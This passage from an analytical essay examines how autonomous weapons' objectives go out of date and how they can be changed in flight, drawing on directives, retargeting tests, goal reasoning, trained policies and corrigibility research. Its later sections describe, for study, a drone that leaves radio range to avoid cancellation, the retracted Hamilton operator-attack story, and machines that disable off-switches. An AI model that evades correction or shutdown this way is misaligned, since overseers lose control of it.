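One objection to Payne is that human subordinates also act on outdated orders. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, almost 29 years after Japan surrendered. He thought leaflets announcing the end of the war were an enemy trick, and gave up only when his former commander came to the island to cancel his orders.

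Payne largely accepted this point. He called drift a case of the principal–agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another without fully knowing or sharing the other's wishes. He thought machines made the problem worse because they act faster and reason differently from people. Onoda's case shows that a person can be as hard to recall as any machine, and in one respect harder, since a drone with a working link could accept a valid order in seconds.

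But Onoda is famous because he was unusual. Most soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can still listen to a radio, talk to local people or notice that the enemy is celebrating. They can also hesitate when an order no longer seems to make sense. A drone has only its sensors and instructions. Nobody has measured how often soldiers and weapons carry out orders that their commanders no longer want, so it is unknown how much the two differ.

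### Mission command

Western armies deal with changing circumstances through a method called mission command. As Payne explained it, commanders describe what they want to achieve and leave the execution to subordinates nearer the action, who can then adapt to events without asking permission. In practice, satellite links have tempted senior officers to interfere in small decisions, a habit known as the "long screwdriver". Payne expected fast autonomous weapons to move decisions back to the front line, where a machine would make them.

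If commanders can rely on a lieutenant who knows only their intent, perhaps they can rely on a machine in the same way. In his book *I, Warbot*, Payne proposed the rule that "a warbot should understand my intentions, and work creatively to achieve them". In her review of the book, *Warbots*, Salisbury (2021) explained that the rule is meant to prevent unintended consequences by having the machine check that it is still acting as its commander wishes, but that the machine should also be able to adapt without constantly seeking permission. An unsupervised weapon cannot check with its commander, so whether it acts as the commander wishes depends on how well it understood the intent at launch.

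Knowing the intent helps with some of the four kinds of change. A lieutenant who knows that the bridge matters only because of the town can leave it alone once the town has fallen. Language models can now do something similar with written orders, at least when they have the relevant facts.

Mission command assumes that the commander's purpose stays the same while the means vary. If a government decides to negotiate, a lieutenant who knows only the old purpose may, for instance, find another way to cut off a town that the diplomats now want to keep supplied. A weapon that could select any target that served its original purpose could likewise do more unwanted damage than one that attacked only the bridges on a list.

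Mission command also relies on a shared understanding that takes years to build. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe leadership as helping people understand why they are fighting, so they can use good judgement on the battlefield. A lieutenant who has served under a commander may correctly guess what that commander would think of an unexpected situation. To rely on a weapon in the same way, an army would need evidence that the weapon could predict the commander's view as accurately, including in situations the commander had never discussed.

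### Contingencies written in advance

Designers could instead specify in advance what the weapon should do if circumstances change. This is sensible when people can precisely define the conditions for an action. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that a machine can then apply one act of judgement to many cases. A commander might instruct a drone to spare the bridge after six in the evening, or to stop attacking if it detects friendly vehicles within a kilometre.

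Such instructions work only if the weapon can detect the condition. A drone without a communications link, for example, cannot apply the instruction "Stop if there is a ceasefire." Time is one of the few conditions that any weapon can check, so designers can make an objective expire.

People also have to think of the condition beforehand. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay recalled the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the American "Star Wars" missile-defence project in the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could write correct software for the project because it would have to rely on assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. He was writing about technical facts, and political contingencies may be even harder to list because they depend on what several governments decide.

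If Payne is right that people learn what they want only when events happen, a contingency plan contains a guess about the planners' own future wishes. The kidney experiment gives this some support, because participants were least consistent about the hardest choices. A commander can say in advance with some confidence that the drone should spare a surrendering crew. But if the commander also sets how many civilian deaths to accept if the front line collapses, that number is much more likely to differ from what they would decide on the day.

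### Short missions

Some weapons fly so briefly that their objectives hardly have time to change. If there is a 1 percent chance in any hour that commanders will stop wanting a particular target attacked, the chance that this happens during a two-minute missile flight is about 0.03 percent. It is about 10 percent for a drone that loiters for ten hours, and 51 percent for a weapon that waits three days. The constant rate is an assumption, but a short flight removes most of the risk for any one weapon.

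An army that launches many weapons still faces some of this risk. At the same rate, about five in every thousand half-hour flights would continue after their commanders no longer wanted the attack. These cases would probably cluster, because a ceasefire affects every weapon in the air at once.

The period in which an objective can go out of date starts when a person last checked that it was still wanted, which may be well before launch. A drone may take off with a target list that somebody approved three days earlier, or with values that its designers chose in peacetime. Parnas noted that programmers used to fly out to navy ships to repair software, and that a missile-defence war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for this. A short mission gives commanders less time to change their minds, but also less time to discover that the objective was already out of date at launch.

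## Changing a weapon's objective during operation

If a weapon's objective is likely to become outdated during flight, someone needs a way to change the weapon's targets, priorities or limits after launch. This change, called reconfiguration, can happen in at least five ways.

| Method | What can change | How fast | What people must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional orders written before launch | Whatever the orders provide for | At once, without a link | Every condition that matters and the right response to it |
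| New targets or weights sent over a data link | Anything the weapon's software has a field for | As fast as people can decide and the message can arrive | The kinds of change they may want, but not the details |
| Goal reasoning | The goal, which the weapon chooses for itself | Usually seconds | What counts as unexpected, and which goal suits which explanation |
| A trained policy that takes a goal as input | The goal, within the range used in training | At once for those goals, after more training for others | The range of goals they may want |
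| A language model that interprets orders | Almost anything a commander can put into words | Seconds after the order arrives | How the model interprets orders, including unusual ones |

An army can combine these methods. A headquarters might send an order over a data link, a language model on the weapon might turn the order into a goal, and a trained policy might carry it out. A mistake at any of these stages would give the weapon the wrong objective.

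### Orders with conditions attached

A weapon that is out of contact can still follow an order such as "spare the bridge after six", but it is hard to write a set of such orders that covers a whole mission. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposed a formal document for this, the advance control directive. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record which medical treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would sign an advance control directive for a machine that will be out of contact, or that will act too fast or too slowly for a person to follow.

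The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it may operate in, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down fast events, such as a missile defence, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so people could examine each decision at a human pace. During the mission, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the response the commander had authorised.

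The directive has to cover what the machine should not do. In one of Devitt's examples, an unmanned vessel passes a stranded boat carrying citizens of its own country. The vessel could help, but that would reveal its position. A sailor would have to decide on the spot, whereas the vessel will follow the directive, or carry on if nobody thought of the case.

Orders that make sense separately can also conflict. Suppose a drone has orders to spare a particular bridge after six and to attack any bridge that enemy tanks are crossing. If tanks cross that bridge at seven, the drone needs a third order to set which of the first two has priority. Two conditions allow only four combinations, so a planner would probably notice this conflict. Twelve conditions allow 4,096, and few planners would check them all by hand.

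Devitt acknowledged that medical experience with advance care directives is discouraging. She cited extensive evidence that the directives often have no connection with the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover all the possibilities. She replied that people can restrict a machine to the functions they are able to plan for, and that the machine won't depart from what was agreed. The first reply is a good reason to use directives for narrow tasks, and her less controversial examples are narrow, such as robots that look for trapped miners or a torpedo sent to disable a ship. The second reply is less reassuring, because the commander's wishes may still change. An unsupervised weapon also has nobody to interpret its directive, as doctors and relatives can for a patient's.

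Devitt added that a directive is valid only if the person who signs it is well informed. If the engineers left out the result of a test in fog, the commander did not really authorise what the weapon does in fog.

### New targets in flight: Golden Horde

A data link lets commanders launch a weapon before they have settled on its objective. The US Air Force tested this in a programme called Golden Horde, which fitted small guided bombs with radios, processors and sensors that detect satellite-navigation jammers. After release, the bombs could share information and choose among targets.

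The bombs did so within limits that a mission planner had loaded beforehand. The planner's rules of engagement set the priorities, and the bombs could use only an approved list of "plays", which are group behaviours that they switch on or off when certain conditions are met. For this reason the Air Force Research Laboratory called the bombs semi-autonomous.

In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 fighter released two bombs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021), the bombs communicated with each other and detected a jammer. The preloaded rules did not make the jammer the highest-priority target, so the bombs jointly identified the two targets with the highest priority. However, incorrectly loaded weapon software kept the new target locations from reaching the navigation system, and both bombs flew to a failsafe location instead.

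The software that chose the targets had therefore worked, but the software that steered the bombs was still using an older instruction. Even a single weapon can hold two versions of its objective, and a change takes effect only when it reaches the part that controls the weapon's movements. The planners had chosen a harmless place for the bombs to hit if this happened.

Engineers corrected the fault and checked the new software in simulations that included the real hardware. AFRL (2021) reported that in the second test, on 19 February 2021, four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times.

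Commanders changed the objective from outside only in the third test, on 25 May 2021. Two F-16s released six bombs, and a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight. AFRL (2021) reported that the test met this objective. It also reported that two bombs made a synchronised attack on a single location, which the timing software could handle without modification.

These tests are good evidence that retargeting in flight is possible, but weak evidence of its reliability. A system that lost half of its updates would still have an even chance of passing a single trial. The releases come from the laboratory that ran the programme, and they do not report how long the update took or how many messages failed. The Air Force had no plans to use the technology in that type of bomb. After the second test, it cancelled planned flights with decoys and focused on a simulation environment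 called the Colosseum.

A link can also carry new values. In the earlier radar example, a fall in the target's value from 1 to 0.25 raised the engagement threshold from 0.90 to 0.973. A headquarters could make that change by sending one number if the designers had let updates change the value or the threshold. If the software has fields only for coordinates and priorities, no one can send it a condition such as "attack the bridge only when it is empty".

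### When only one weapon gets the message

An update that would work well if every weapon received it can do harm if only some do. In the earlier example, two weapons each hit with probability 0.5, and the two targets are worth 10 and 6. The original plan assigns weapon A to the target worth 10 and weapon B to the other. Headquarters then swaps the assignments, perhaps because B has drifted closer to the more valuable target. Under either plan, each target faces one weapon, and the expected surviving value is 5 + 3 = 8.

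If A receives the new plan and B does not, both attack the target worth 6. The target worth 10 is certain to survive, and the target worth 6 survives with probability 0.25, so the expected surviving value is 10 + 1.5 = 11.5. Each weapon correctly follows a sensible plan, but the result is much worse than if neither had received an update. If only B receives the new plan, both attack the target worth 10, and the expected surviving value is 8.5.

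Suppose each weapon has an independent 90 percent chance of receiving the message. Both receive it 81 percent of the time, exactly one does 18 percent of the time, and neither does 1 percent of the time. The expected surviving value after sending the update is then about 8.36, compared with 8 for leaving the plan alone. If the outcomes when only one weapon receives the update stay this bad, headquarters should send it only if the new plan would reduce the surviving value by more than about 0.44 when both weapons receive it. Small improvements to a plan may therefore not be worth sending over a poor link.

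Husain and Porter proposed combat aircraft that would each act on their own copy of a shared map of targets, allies and forbidden places. An aircraft that lost contact could therefore attack using an outdated map. They suggested keeping the map in a blockchain, a shared record that participants can rebuild in the right order after missing some entries. This would correct the aircraft's map once it was back in contact, but could not undo an attack it had already made.

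Designers could program each weapon to keep the old plan until all the others have confirmed the new one, but a confirmation can also get lost. If A confirms and receives no reply, it cannot determine whether B received the confirmation and is about to switch. Adding another message creates the same uncertainty about whether that message arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no fixed exchange over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they will act together. More messages make a mismatch less likely but add delay.

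Some updates do no harm when only part of the group receives them. If headquarters removes the bridge from the target list and only A receives the message, B may still attack the bridge, but the bridge is in no more danger than before. Over a bad link, removing targets is therefore safer than reassigning them, which is another reason to treat the two kinds of update differently.

### False and garbled updates

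Interference can alter a message in transit, so engineers usually attach a short check value calculated from the message's contents. The receiver rejects the message if the contents and check value do not match. A 16-bit check value would let through about one randomly garbled message in 65,000.

An enemy can still compose a false order with a correct check value of this kind. Armed forces therefore use secret keys to authenticate messages. But a weapon may lack the right key, like the Patriot battery whose identification codes nobody had loaded, and would then reject a genuine order from its own side. Authentication also cannot catch an officer's mistaken coordinates, because the order really comes from that officer. A weapon could reject coordinates outside its permitted area, or repeat the order back for confirmation while the link lasts.

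How certain a weapon should be that an order is genuine before obeying it depends on the harm each mistake would do. If obeying a false order to attack would do 90 units of harm and ignoring a genuine one would do 10, the weapon should obey only if the order is more than 90 percent likely to be genuine. For an order to stop, the harms may be reversed, and the weapon should then obey if the order is more than 10 percent likely to be genuine. It is therefore reasonable to make a search drone easier to stop than to start. However, this also makes it easier for an enemy to stop a weapon with fake orders. That could be disastrous for a gun that protects a ship, so the gun may need equally strict checks on both kinds of order.

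Communication delays can cause a weapon to follow an outdated order. If headquarters sends "attack the bridge" at noon and "spare the bridge" at one, but the messages arrive in reverse, a weapon that obeys the latest arrival will attack. Numbering the orders in the sequence they are sent prevents this, since the weapon can ignore any order with a lower number than the one it already has.

### Goal reasoning

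A weapon without a communications link could still change its goal in response to what it detects. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and elsewhere have studied this as goal reasoning. In 1991, Fox and Krause called for systems able to reason about their own goals. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) tested an early example, a program called ARTUE, in software for training naval officers.

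Such a program makes a plan together with a forecast of what should happen at each stage. It then goes through four steps, which Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, defined roughly as follows:

- Discrepancy detection: compare what has happened with the forecast. A ship carrying cargo, for example, finds signs of a storm that the plan did not predict.
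- Explanation: propose a cause, in this case that a storm is approaching.
- Goal generation: form a goal that responds to the explanation, such as getting the ship to shelter.
- Goal management: add the new goal to the list, change or delete others, and choose which to pursue next. ARTUE gives each goal a fixed level of importance, so shelter can take priority over delivering the cargo.

A planner then works out how to reach the chosen goal, and the cycle begins again.

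In the bridge example, the cycle might start when a drone that expected enemy trucks detects vehicles of the type its own army uses. Friendly troops may have taken the town, in which case the drone should spare the bridge. Or the enemy may be driving captured vehicles, in which case the bridge matters as much as before. Because both explanations fit what the drone detected but lead to opposite goals, goal reasoning depends heavily on the second step, explaining the surprise. Detecting surprises better would not help much if the drone explained them wrongly.

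People have to supply the knowledge that links explanations to goals. In ARTUE, experts wrote it as rules. Powell and colleagues tested whether a version of the program could learn it instead. When unsure which goal to choose, the program could ask an expert, or propose a general rule and ask whether the rule was right. After each run, the expert could also criticise its choices. For instance, if the program had connected seeking shelter with the position of a helicopter, the expert could point out that only the storm mattered.

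They trained it for 30 runs in each of two scenarios and repeated the process ten times. In one scenario, a ship had to deal with submarines, mines and a vessel in distress; in the other, a storm, an iceberg and a sinking ship. Another program stood in for the expert. They used the performance of ARTUE with its hand-written rules as the standard.

| | Submarine hunt | Iceberg |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed to stay at 90% of the standard or above | 5 | 15 |
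| Average number of questions to the expert | 26.9 | 11.2 |

The program learned quickly only when the expert corrected its errors. When the expert pointed out only some of them, it took longer to reach about the same level. When the expert criticised nothing, the program sometimes failed catastrophically because it made a wrong assumption early on that it could not correct by asking questions. An unsupervised weapon that kept learning in flight would also have nobody to correct it. The results therefore favour finishing the learning before launch, with somebody checking for mistakes.

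### Separate goals or one set of costs

Some researchers doubt that a weapon or robot needs a separate system for choosing goals. In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) argued that a planner can manage with a single goal, minimising total cost, if designers assign a cost to each bad event. They tested this on a grid of 49 squares, where a navy ship protected four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines. Moving the navy ship cost 1 point, losing it cost 40, and losing a cargo ship cost 80.

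At each step the planner generated 30 possible arrangements of ships and submarines, based on what it had observed so far. For every available move it planned five steps ahead in each arrangement, then took the move with the lowest average penalty. Across 200 random worlds it had lower penalties than ships that patrolled a fixed route or rushed to protect whichever cargo ship had just come under attack. Only a planner that was given the submarines' positions did better. The ship controlled by the original planner also began to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal.

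The original ARTUE study reported that the program did worse when any of its components was missing. McKenney and Ruml replied that an engine also fails without its carburettor, which does not prove that fuel injection would be worse. This is a fair criticism of the earlier evidence, but they did not run ARTUE on their own task. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a planner can work without explicit goals than that it works equally well without them. Their planner also had unlimited time between the ship's moves.

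This design makes it easy for people to change the objective. Suppose headquarters lowers the cost of losing a cargo ship from 80 to 30. From its next move, the planner would save the navy ship, whose loss has a cost of 40, over a cargo ship if it could save only one. Nobody would have to write a new rule or list the situations in which it applied. But the cost of losing a cargo ship affects every decision, so lowering it might also lead the navy ship to stop patrolling dangerous squares, which headquarters may not have intended.

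### Changing goals too often

A weapon that can change its goal may do so repeatedly. Suppose a drone is ten minutes' flight from each of two equally valuable targets, which lie in opposite directions, and it re-estimates their values every minute with random errors. If it always flies toward the target with the higher estimate, the chance that the same target will rank higher ten times in a row is about 0.2 percent. The drone will probably fly back and forth until its fuel runs low.

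One remedy is to switch only if the new goal's extra value exceeds what is lost by switching. Suppose the current target is worth 10 and turning round uses fuel worth 1 point. The drone should carry on if the alternative is worth 10.5, but turn if it is worth 12. A planner that deducts the remaining travel from each target's value gets much of this protection automatically, because the remaining distance to the current target shrinks as the drone flies towards it. Early goal-reasoning systems often lacked this protection. Wilson and Aha wrote in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* that their previous models had used no cost estimates, chose one goal at a time in reaction to events, and ignored the effect on the longer mission.

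Commanders can cause the same problem by sending updates over a data link. If intelligence officers revise the target ranking every few minutes and send each revision, a slow drone may never reach any target. A headquarters could send a new ranking only when it improves on the old one by a minimum amount. Neither the headquarters nor the weapon should apply this threshold to a ceasefire or a new limit, because a delay can lead to an unwanted attack.

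### Policies trained by reward

Changing a number is enough for a weapon that stores a threshold or a planner that stores costs, but it does not work for a policy trained by reward. A policy is a function that turns a situation into an action, usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions in simulation, receives a reward for each, and gradually adjusts its internal weights to collect more. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise the expected total reward:

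$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; E\left[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In flight, the weapon uses only the finished policy:

$$a_t = \pi_{\theta^*}(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the action. The reward $r$ appears in the first formula but not the second. Suppose engineers trained a policy with a reward of 1 for a valid hit and −9 for a false engagement, and the commander now thinks −99 would be right. If the weapon used a stored threshold, someone could change it from 0.90 to 0.99. The trained policy doesn't store the −9 as a separate number that someone could change. During training, it influenced perhaps millions of weights, along with everything else the network learned. Engineers would have to retrain the policy with the new reward, then test it again.

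One way to change a weapon's objective is to prepare several policies in advance. Husain and Porter suggested uploading whichever policy suits the mission into the same aircraft. This is quick but limits commanders to those policies.

Another possibility is to train a single goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi_\theta(s, g)$, which takes the goal $g$ as an input along with the state $s$. In each training run, the simulator picks a different goal and rewards the policy for achieving it. A commander can then change $g in flight. The input can also include values, such as the penalty for a false engagement. If engineers train the policy with penalties between 1 and 100, a commander can choose any penalty in that range for a mission, but the policy may handle a penalty of 1,000 badly. Even within the range, engineers should check that the policy attacks less readily as the penalty rises, because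 the input may have less influence than intended.

### Learning the wrong goal

A policy may also have learned a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained policy often ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. The reward had been correct, since the policy earned it only by getting the coin, but in training, running to the end of the level always meant getting the coin. The mistake became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels.

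In a weapon's training simulator, rocket launchers might always stand near radars. A policy rewarded for finding launchers could then learn to fly to radars instead. It would score perfectly in the simulator, but in operation it would also fly to a radar beside an airport. Giving the policy an input that specifies its goal does not necessarily solve this. If the goal "launcher" always came with desert scenery in training and the goal "bridge" always came with a river, the policy could have learned to respond to the scenery. If a commander then changed the goal from "bridge" to "launcher" while the weapon was over a river, its behavior might not change. Designers can find such mistakes by testing combinations of goals and surroundings that training did not include, but only if they think of the right combinations.

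### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The best-known military use of such policies is in air combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which computer programs fought simulated dogfights. The winner, made by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real aircraft would have. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. The contest did not enforce those rules, so a program could win without following them. The program pursued the goal its designers had rewarded, unlike the policy in the coin game, but the reward left out the danger of collision, which real pilots care about.

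Tests then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. AFRL described 12 flight tests in December 2022. The laboratory's AI agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range, and DARPA's agents flew close dogfights against simulated opponents. The same aircraft could do two different jobs with different agents in control, much as Husain and Porter had proposed. According to DARPA, its agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot in 2023, and the tests continued in 2024.

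Kohler, of the 412th Test Wing's public affairs office, reported that in April 2026 the X-62A, under AI control, used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) quoted Lockheed Martin as saying that upgrades would connect the aircraft's sensors, combat systems and AI agents in a mesh network. Such a network could in principle carry new objectives. DARPA and the Air Force have since put an AI agent in control of another F-16 for a programme on combat beyond visual range. The programme's outgoing manager told DARPA that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in a real war.

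These flights are strong evidence that a trained policy can fly a fighter and carry out a demanding task, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a new objective mid-flight. A policy that completes an intercept well may still respond badly if a commander tells it halfway through to escort the other aircraft instead.

### Language models as interpreters of orders

Fixed formats and trained goals limit what a commander can ask for. A language model could accept an instruction in ordinary language, such as "leave the bridge alone unless they try to retake the town". To follow it, the model has to work out which bridge the commander means, who "they" are, and what counts as trying to retake the town, since three tanks moving toward the town might be an attack or a patrol.

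The model could first translate the order into a fixed form. The form might list the bridge as a forbidden target, with an exception if at least 20 enemy armoured vehicles come within two kilometres. Ordinary software could then reject any translation that breaks a constraint, and the commander could read the form and raise the threshold from 20 vehicles to 40. After the link fails, the model can still apply the form, but nobody can approve a new one.

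The model could instead keep the sentence and consult it at every decision, as a lieutenant would. This works better for events that no form covers. But the model may interpret "try to retake" differently from one minute to the next, and the commander cannot check the interpretation beforehand. The German experiment with simulated interceptors had the same drawback.

If a language model interprets 98 percent of orders correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 64 percent chance of misinterpreting at least one order in 50. People misread orders too, but they can often ask what the commander meant. A weapon can ask only while it has a communications link. Designers also have to keep orders separate from other text the weapon picks up, such as road signs or intercepted messages, because a language model may mistake instructions in that text for orders.

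Language models may be more useful before launch than during flight. A model could generate several hundred situations that a draft directive does not settle, with a question for the commander about each, such as what to do if tanks cross the bridge after six. Powell and colleagues' experiment used a program to question an expert in a similar way. Questioning the commander before launch would expose many gaps and conflicts while they could still be fixed, though it would not reveal what the commander will want tomorrow.

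### The growth in cases to test

Every way of changing the objective adds situations that engineers need to test. A directive with 20 yes-or-no conditions has about a million combinations. With a learning system like the one Husain and Porter proposed, people don't have to write a rule for each combination, but the weapon may still encounter the same situations, so learning does not reduce the testing.

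Updates further increase the number of cases. Suppose headquarters may send any of five updates during a flight. Any of them may get lost, and the rest may arrive in any order, so a weapon could receive 326 different sequences. With ten possible updates, there are nearly ten million. Two weapons that have to work together could receive more than 106,000 pairs of sequences with only five possible updates.

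Designers can reduce these numbers by sending the complete objective each time, with a version number, and having the weapon keep only the newest version. After ten updates, the weapon will hold one of eleven versions, whatever was lost or delayed, and two weapons can hold only 121 combinations of versions. Engineers would still have to test what happens when a new version arrives at a bad time, such as halfway through a dive. Sending complete objectives also makes messages longer and therefore easier to disrupt. The Golden Horde approach of allowing only approved plays also reduces the number of cases, by limiting what any update can make the weapons do.

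Such a count is impossible for orders in ordinary language, because there is no limit to the sentences a commander might write, so engineers can only test a sample. As with false engagements, showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent orders without a mistake. That result would apply only to orders like those in the sample, and a tired officer in a crisis may write something quite different.

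## Whether a utility maximiser would accept a new objective

All these ways of changing an objective assume that the weapon will adopt the new one. Since at least 2008, some AI researchers have argued that a machine that maximises expected utility may have a reason to prevent the change. A machine is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without acting to prevent it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used a broader definition, under which the machine also does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and builds only machines that people can also correct.

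The argument that a machine would resist a new objective has three premises:

- The machine ranks outcomes by its present objective.
- It can foresee that people may change that objective.
- At least one of its possible actions affects whether they succeed.

If all three are true, the machine scores the change as a loss. It will act to prevent the change whenever doing so would reduce its expected utility by less than the change would.

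Suppose a drone plans its own route to a bridge, and destroying the bridge is worth 10. On the direct route it stays in radio contact, and there is a 30 percent chance that headquarters will cancel the attack. A second route, behind some hills, blocks the signal and uses extra fuel worth 1. The direct route scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the hidden route scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the drone flies behind the hills. The chance of cancellation lowers the direct route's score just as a chance of bad weather stopping the attack would, so the drone needs no fear of being switched off to avoid radio contact. Learning that its commanders no longer wanted the bridge destroyed would not change the scores, because its utility function counts destroyed bridges.

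The designers could deduct 3 points for leaving radio range, which would lower the hidden route's score to 6. But the planner might then find that flying faster gets the drone to the bridge before headquarters can react. Soares and colleagues objected to such penalties because the machine still searches for ways to avoid correction, and the designers have to anticipate them all. They wanted a machine with no incentive to search for them.

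### Hamilton's thought experiment

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a similar story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. According to PolitiFact, he described a simulated drone that had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was preferred, so it responded to "no-go" decisions by attacking the operator. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

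No such test took place. On 2 June 2023 the society added a correction saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Gizmodo quoted him as saying, "We've never run that experiment," though he still thought the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied running the simulation, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* found no evidence that the incident happened as first described.

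The story is therefore no evidence of how real drones behave, but it does illustrate the argument. The drone scores points for destroying sites, the operator's refusals lower its score, and it can stop the refusals. The attack on the tower also shows the weakness of penalties, since the designers had penalised only one way of silencing the operator.

The story works only if the drone may attack when it receives no answer. If each attack needed a "go", the drone could not score at all after killing the operator. This requirement would protect the operator from the drone, but it would also give the drone an incentive to obtain approval, perhaps by reporting a doubtful target as certain.

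### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed changing the first premise. Its robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. If it waits, the human's decision gives it information about what the human wants, much as a second look gives a weapon information about a target.

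Suppose a weapon estimates that an attack is worth 10 to its commander with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Attacking without asking has an expected utility of 8 − 4 = 4, and switching off has a utility of 0. If the weapon defers to a commander who always judges correctly, only the good attacks go ahead, so deferring has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Commanders make mistakes, however. If the commander wrongly stops good attacks and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate $e$, deferring is worth

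$$8(1-e) - 4e = 8 - 12e$$

This is more than 4 if the commander errs less than a third of the time. The acceptable error rate falls quickly as the weapon becomes more certain.

| Probability that the commander would want the attack | Attacking without asking | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
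| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A weapon that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring, and loses if the commander makes a mistake. Calibration therefore affects obedience as well as accuracy. Suppose the weapon reports a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.80, and the commander errs 10 percent of the time. At the true probability, deferring is worth 6.8 and attacking alone is worth 4, but the weapon would calculate that attacking alone is better.

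A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that should not let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. They assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended their results to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have.

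Whether the weapon defers depends partly on the pattern of the commander's errors. Suppose a cautious commander never allows a bad attack but stops 60 percent of the attacks that the weapon's utility function counts as good. Deferring is then worth only 3.2, so the weapon would attack without asking. But the commander may be stopping those attacks because civilian harm matters more than the designers assumed, in which case the weapon would be treating the commander's real values as mistakes.

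A weapon made very uncertain about what its commander wants would defer more but be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot in their game produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that the loss from exaggerating the uncertainty grew with the number of actions available to it. They also noted that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the off switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

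*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out a more basic difficulty, which is that the result applies only to a machine already trying to serve a human's utility, and nobody reliably knows how to build one. The drone behind the hills counts bridges instead, so an order to stop gives it no reason to lower its estimate of the attack's value. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which reviews later versions of the game, notes that even a machine with the right aim may resist if it has information that the human lacks. For example, a drone may treat an order to stop as a mistake if its camera shows an empty road and the order is based on an hour-old picture of a bus there.

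### Utility indifference

Another approach leaves the objective alone and removes the incentive to resist. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turned against people. An ordinary utility maximiser would have a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed adjusting the system's utility function so that it assigned the same utility to being blown up as to carrying on.

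A fixed reward for accepting correction does not achieve this. In the bridge example, if the drone scores 6 when headquarters cancels the attack, the direct route is worth 8.8, so the drone still prefers the hidden route, which is worth 9. If it scores 15, the direct route is worth 11.5, but a cancellation is now worth more than destroying the bridge, so the drone could gain by flying towards a hospital to make headquarters stop it.

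Soares and colleagues studied a version of Armstrong's method that calculates the reward for each action. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal operation and $U_S$ the one that rewards shutting down. If people order a shutdown after action $a$, the machine receives $U_S$ plus a correction:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no shutdown};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{shutdown};\, a]$$

With this correction, the machine's expected utility is the same whether or not the order comes. The drone scores 10 on the direct route either way, so it no longer spends a point of fuel to hide. If the order arrives, the drone obeys it, because the correction is by then a constant and $U_S$ alone determines which action is best.

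The method has two serious flaws. The first is that the machine will not give up any utility to remain correctable. If staying in radio contact uses fuel worth 0.1, the direct route scores 9.9 and a route out of contact scores 10, so the drone goes out of contact. Before any order arrives, it chooses as if none could come, so it would not save fuel for a return flight. A machine that builds or programs others would likewise make no effort to ensure they obey shutdown orders.

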